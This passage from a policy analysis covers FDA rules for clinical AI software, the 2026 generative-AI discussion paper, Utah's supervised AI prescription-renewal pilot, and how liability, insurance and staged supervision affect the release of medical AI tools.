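In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. It generally treated software as directing the doctor, and therefore as a device, if the software gave a single answer, gave a risk score for a specific disease, or supported urgent decisions. In February 2023, petitioners asked the FDA to withdraw the guidance. According to Friedman, they argued among other things that urgency affects only whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, not whether the software makes one, and that a sufficiently transparent vendor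 might satisfy the review condition.

The FDA accepted half of this argument in its January 2026 guidance. It now considers urgency under the independent-review condition, but still concludes that a clinician facing a critical, urgent decision is unlikely to have time for a review. It cites automation bias as a reason, since people rely more on a machine's suggestion when they cannot consider other information. The sepsis alarm was a device under the 2022 guidance and is still a device under the new guidance.

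The larger change is that the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules on software that gives a single answer, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Without FDA review, a program can now use weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to predict a patient's long-term risk of heart disease. The FDA will still regulate a program that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. A program may also turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a recommended diagnosis, but the FDA still oversees programs that find the abnormalities in the image itself.

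Relaxing the rules should help useful, low-risk software reach doctors faster, but it also eases the release of software that gives a single diagnosis, the kind of output doctors may find hardest to question. A doctor shown only one diagnosis can agree without comparing it with alternatives. The vendor also makes the first judgment about whether only one option is appropriate, and that judgment may be wrong for an unusual patient.

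The new policy is less secure for vendors than the Cures Act exemption. Software covered by the policy is still legally a device, and the FDA could resume enforcing its rules without a new law.

### Easier review for devices that keep a clinician

Supervision can also help software that does need FDA review. One category of such software notifies a specialist when a scan may show an emergency, such as a stroke. According to the regulation that Friedman reproduces, this software does not remove cases from the reading queue, and the normal standard of care remains the default for every patient. If the software misses a stroke, the patient should therefore be no worse off than without it, provided that radiologists do not start treating unflagged scans as less urgent. This lower risk helps justify regulating the software as a moderate-risk device that can use the 510(k) route. The American Hospital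 Association (AHA, 2025) told the FDA that more than 96% of over 1,240 authorized AI devices had come through 510(k).

Vendors of such devices usually state on the label that a clinician makes the decision. Friedman collected examples going back to 2014. The label of CLEWICU, which predicts when intensive-care patients will deteriorate, says that "no therapeutic decisions should be made based solely on" its predictions. The label of Viz SDH, which looks for bleeding around the brain, tells clinicians to view the full images and evaluate the patient before acting.

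Such a statement can support the vendor's case for easier review, and after an injury the vendor can show it to a jury as proof that the doctor was responsible. HeartWise used its licence in a similar way. But if radiologists catch only 40% of the tool's errors, the regulator and the court may both credit the vendor with protection that the patient mostly did not receive. The FDA could address this by asking any vendor that relies on supervision to measure the catch rate and print it on the label.

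### The 2026 consultation on generative AI

Generative AI fits these rules badly because one model can write a summary, suggest a diagnosis and order a test. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by October 19. The FDA says the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy.

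The FDA's discussion paper proposes judging risk by the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output and by how independently the software acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a scale of independence that runs from general information, through advice to take a particular action, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. Supervision would thus remain a reason to treat a product as less risky. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports the related idea that tools for patients may need tighter controls, because patients are less able than clinicians to recognize an error.

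The FDA also raises the possibility of a "competency-based" review of software, inspired by clinicians' credentials, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). A new doctor passes exams, works under supervision, and gradually gets more freedom. The comparison has limits because software, unlike a doctor, can suddenly be replaced by a new version. Many medical products will run on another company's general model, and the FDA asked how device makers could detect and respond to changes in it.

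The most important question for speed is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a sale in return for close monitoring afterwards. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) interprets the question as a sign that the agency may be open to this. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) is more cautious, noting that the FDA's device centre has in practice been reluctant to accept data collected after a sale as a substitute for proof beforehand.

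The FDA received more than 500 comments on its framework for generative AI medical devices, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Business groups want the agency to take account of the clinician. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the assessment of harm should reflect "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer". It also warns that sharp boundaries between risk levels could lead vendors to design products around the boundaries rather than the actual danger. That is a fair concern, and the Cures Act conditions already create such boundaries. The Chamber avoids the question of which of its members should pay for errors, because they include hospitals as well as device makers and AI companies.

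Doctors and hospitals want developers to bear more of the responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The AMA called for oversight based on risk. Some of this disagreement is older than the discussion paper. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways.

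The two sides also disagree about monitoring, which any faster route would depend on. In an earlier consultation, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that AI models that do not change after sale may not need monitoring, as MedTech Dive reported. But an unchanged model can become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients, and less safe if its supervisors stop checking it carefully.

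No device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive, and some developers are waiting for guidance. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years, as it did after the FDA's first discussion paper on AI in 2019. Uncertainty about the rules is already delaying these developers, whatever happens to their liability.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

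Utah is testing a way to withdraw supervision in stages. A 2024 law allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to temporarily relax state rules for a company that agrees to certain terms. In January 2026 the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions.

According to Politico, the software can renew about 190 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, but not painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder or injections. The patient answers questions about their health and pays $4, and the software refers uncertain cases to a physician. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the pharmacy receives them. After that, the software can renew drugs in that class without a physician checking each case first.

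Doctronic's malpractice insurance covers the software, and Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI said in October 2026 that Utah was considering shared liability, as Tanner reported. Both matter because a patient harmed by an unsupervised prescription renewal would have no reviewing physician to sue.

Prescription renewals are a sensible place to start, since a clinician has already chosen the drug and a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets for lack of an appointment can also come to harm. The main danger is that something has changed since the drug was prescribed. For example, some blood-pressure drugs can raise potassium to dangerous levels if the patient's kidneys are failing, and the patient may feel well and answer every question honestly. A physician checking the record may notice that the last blood test was two years ago.

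Before the pilot, Doctronic gave the state data showing that its treatment plans matched those of human clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This result is encouraging but only loosely relevant, because urgent care mostly involves new complaints and agreement with a clinician does not show that either was right.

The 250 reviews are more relevant, but they can rule out only fairly common errors. If physicians find no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. If the true rate is one in 2,000, the chance that even one occurs among the first 250 renewals is about 12%. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the state would need to review about 6,000 renewals if physicians noticed every error, or about 15,000 if they noticed only 40%.

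Physicians don't need to check 15,000 renewals in every class, because many errors, such as overlooking a pregnancy, will be the same across classes, so the state can pool some of the results. The state could also have physicians decide some cases before seeing the software's answer, and plant test cases with known dangers. Checking a random sample after the first 250 would help find rarer errors, and physicians should return to checking every case if Doctronic changes the underlying model.

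The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Politico that AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and physicians. Some AMA members have a financial interest in that position because they earn money from renewal visits. But the objection has force after the first 250 cases, when the pilot removes the physician check that the AMA considers essential.

Federal law may also limit the model. Under FDA guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients rather than professionals is a device. A program that renews prescriptions without a professional reading its output is unlikely to qualify for an exemption that depends on professional review. Utah can relax its own rules on who may prescribe, but it can't waive federal device law. The FDA has said that some AI agents may not be devices, but it hasn't explained which ones.

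### Does liability slow adoption?

In a 2023 AMA survey of about 1,100 physicians, nearly nine in ten said that not being liable for an AI model's errors was important to their adopting it. However, it was an easy question to say yes to, since few people would call protection from lawsuits unimportant. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of physicians in the AMA's surveys who used AI rose from 38% to 66% without any major liability reform.

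Health systems tend to mention obstacles other than liability first. In late 2024, Eric Poon and colleagues surveyed 43 large US health systems. Immature tools were a major barrier for 77% of them, financial concerns for 47% and regulatory uncertainty for 40%. Some of those worried about regulation may have been thinking of liability, but the results suggest that many hospitals were mainly waiting for better products. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so liability may now make up a larger share of the remaining obstacles.

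These surveys cover all kinds of AI, and much of what doctors adopted early was software for paperwork. Liability is more likely to delay tools that can seriously injure someone. The best evidence comes from medical devices, where companies introduced fewer new products of the same type while patients were suing them, and high-risk products reached the market faster after *Riegel*. Those studies are more convincing than a survey because they measured what companies did.

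The standoff between hospitals and the leading AI companies over agents fits this pattern. According to Tanner, Anderson said health systems were "deeply concerned" about agents in high-risk uses. An agent can act on its own, perhaps by ordering a test or changing an appointment, and clinicians may not know why. Hospitals also fear that an agent could leave their protected systems and expose patients' records.

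This dispute complicates the case for limiting vendor liability, because patients benefit only when the AI company and the hospital both agree to a deal. A limit might persuade the company to offer an agent sooner, but it would leave the hospital with more of the risk, so the hospital might wait longer to buy the agent.

Uncertainty about risk can stop a deal that would be worthwhile on average. Suppose an agent would save a hospital $500,000 a year but could cause an error that costs $2 million. If the yearly chance of that error is one in ten, the expected loss is $200,000, which is less than the savings, so the hospital should accept. If the chance is one in three, the expected loss is about $667,000 and the hospital should refuse. A hospital that can't tell which figure is right may sensibly wait, even if the lower one is correct.

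### Releasing too early and waiting too long

Both early release and delay can injure patients, and the two can be compared with a simple calculation. Suppose a vendor has a new mammogram tool for 300 clinics. If it works as hoped, it will prevent 100 serious injuries a year. If it has a hidden flaw, it will cause 150 equally serious injuries a year. A one-year trial would be certain to reveal the flaw, and the vendor would then cancel the tool.

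If the chance of a flaw is 20%, waiting for the trial costs patients an expected 80 injuries that the tool would have prevented (80% of 100). Releasing the tool now risks an expected 30 injuries (20% of 150) for every year until somebody discovers the flaw and withdraws it. Early release is therefore better for patients if the discovery takes less than about two years and eight months:

Longest acceptable time to find the flaw = (0.8 × 100) ÷ (0.2 × 150) = 2.67 years

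If the chance of a flaw is 50%, the limit falls to eight months. If supervising radiologists prevented 40% of the injuries that the flaw would otherwise cause, the limit would rise to about four years and five months at the lower risk and to about 13 months at the 50% risk.

The right time to release a tool depends heavily on how quickly its errors are discovered. A cancer the tool missed may not appear for a year or two, which is too late if the chance of a flaw is 50%. Planting scans with known results among the real ones could reveal the flaw much sooner. A sepsis alarm's failures usually show within days, though a hospital still has to notice that the alarm should have sounded.

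The vendor may profit from releasing a tool even when waiting would be better for patients. Suppose the tool would bring in $30 million in its first year, each injury costs $500,000, and there is a 50% chance that the tool has a flaw that would take a year to find. Releasing it now would prevent an expected 50 injuries and cause an expected 75, so patients would be better off if the vendor waited. If the vendor had to pay for all the injuries it caused, it would expect to pay $37.5 million and would wait. If a law halved its liability, it would expect to pay $18.75 million and would release the tool. It would also release the tool under full liability if only three in ten injured patients received any compensation.

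With the 20% chance of a flaw, the vendor would expect to pay at most $15 million and would release the tool even under full liability. Releasing it is also better for patients. In this example, full liability delays only the riskier version, which should be delayed. But if the tool brought in only $10 million, for instance, full liability would also delay the safer version, as supporters of a limit fear.

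### Which approach is fastest without being reckless?

A liability limit is the simplest of the options and could lead vendors to release products they are holding back. But it speeds up bad products as well as good ones, and it doesn't make hospitals less reluctant to take on the remaining risk. It would be most useful for a cheap tool that greatly benefits patients but earns the vendor too little to cover even a modest risk.

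Staged supervision is better at separating good products from bad ones. A vendor could begin in "shadow mode", in which the software runs on real cases but nobody acts on its output. Clinicians could then check every case, and later only a sample. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the FDA to explain when shadow-mode results would be enough to support a product's review. Shadow mode exposes patients to very little risk, but it also gives them no benefit, and it can't show how doctors will behave once they see the output. The stages also take up clinicians' time, which may be hard to justify for a tool with small benefits.

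Insurance can end a standoff because it gives the hospital a solvent party to seek compensation from. It works poorly at the start, when the insurer has no claims history, but staged supervision would supply the missing data. An insurer might charge a high premium while physicians check the first few hundred cases, then lower it as evidence accumulates. The insurer would also have its own reason to object if the vendor wanted to drop the checks too soon. For products that can cause serious harm, combining insurance with staged supervision looks more promising than limiting liability, though Doctronic's arrangement is only one example and covers a fairly safe task.

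Researchers could test whether liability delays deployment by recording when each product was ready, when the FDA decided on it, when each hospital signed a contract, and when clinicians began to use it. If hospitals spend two months evaluating a tool and ten months negotiating who will pay for its errors, liability is a serious cause of delay. If the software sits unused for a year because nobody has connected it to the hospital's records, a liability limit would do little to speed deployment.

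A vendor could also run an experiment by offering insured contracts, in which it pays for the software's errors, to a random half of the hospitals on its sales list and its standard terms to the rest. Researchers would compare how long each group took to start using the software and how many patient injuries each group had from the day of the offer, including those at hospitals still negotiating.
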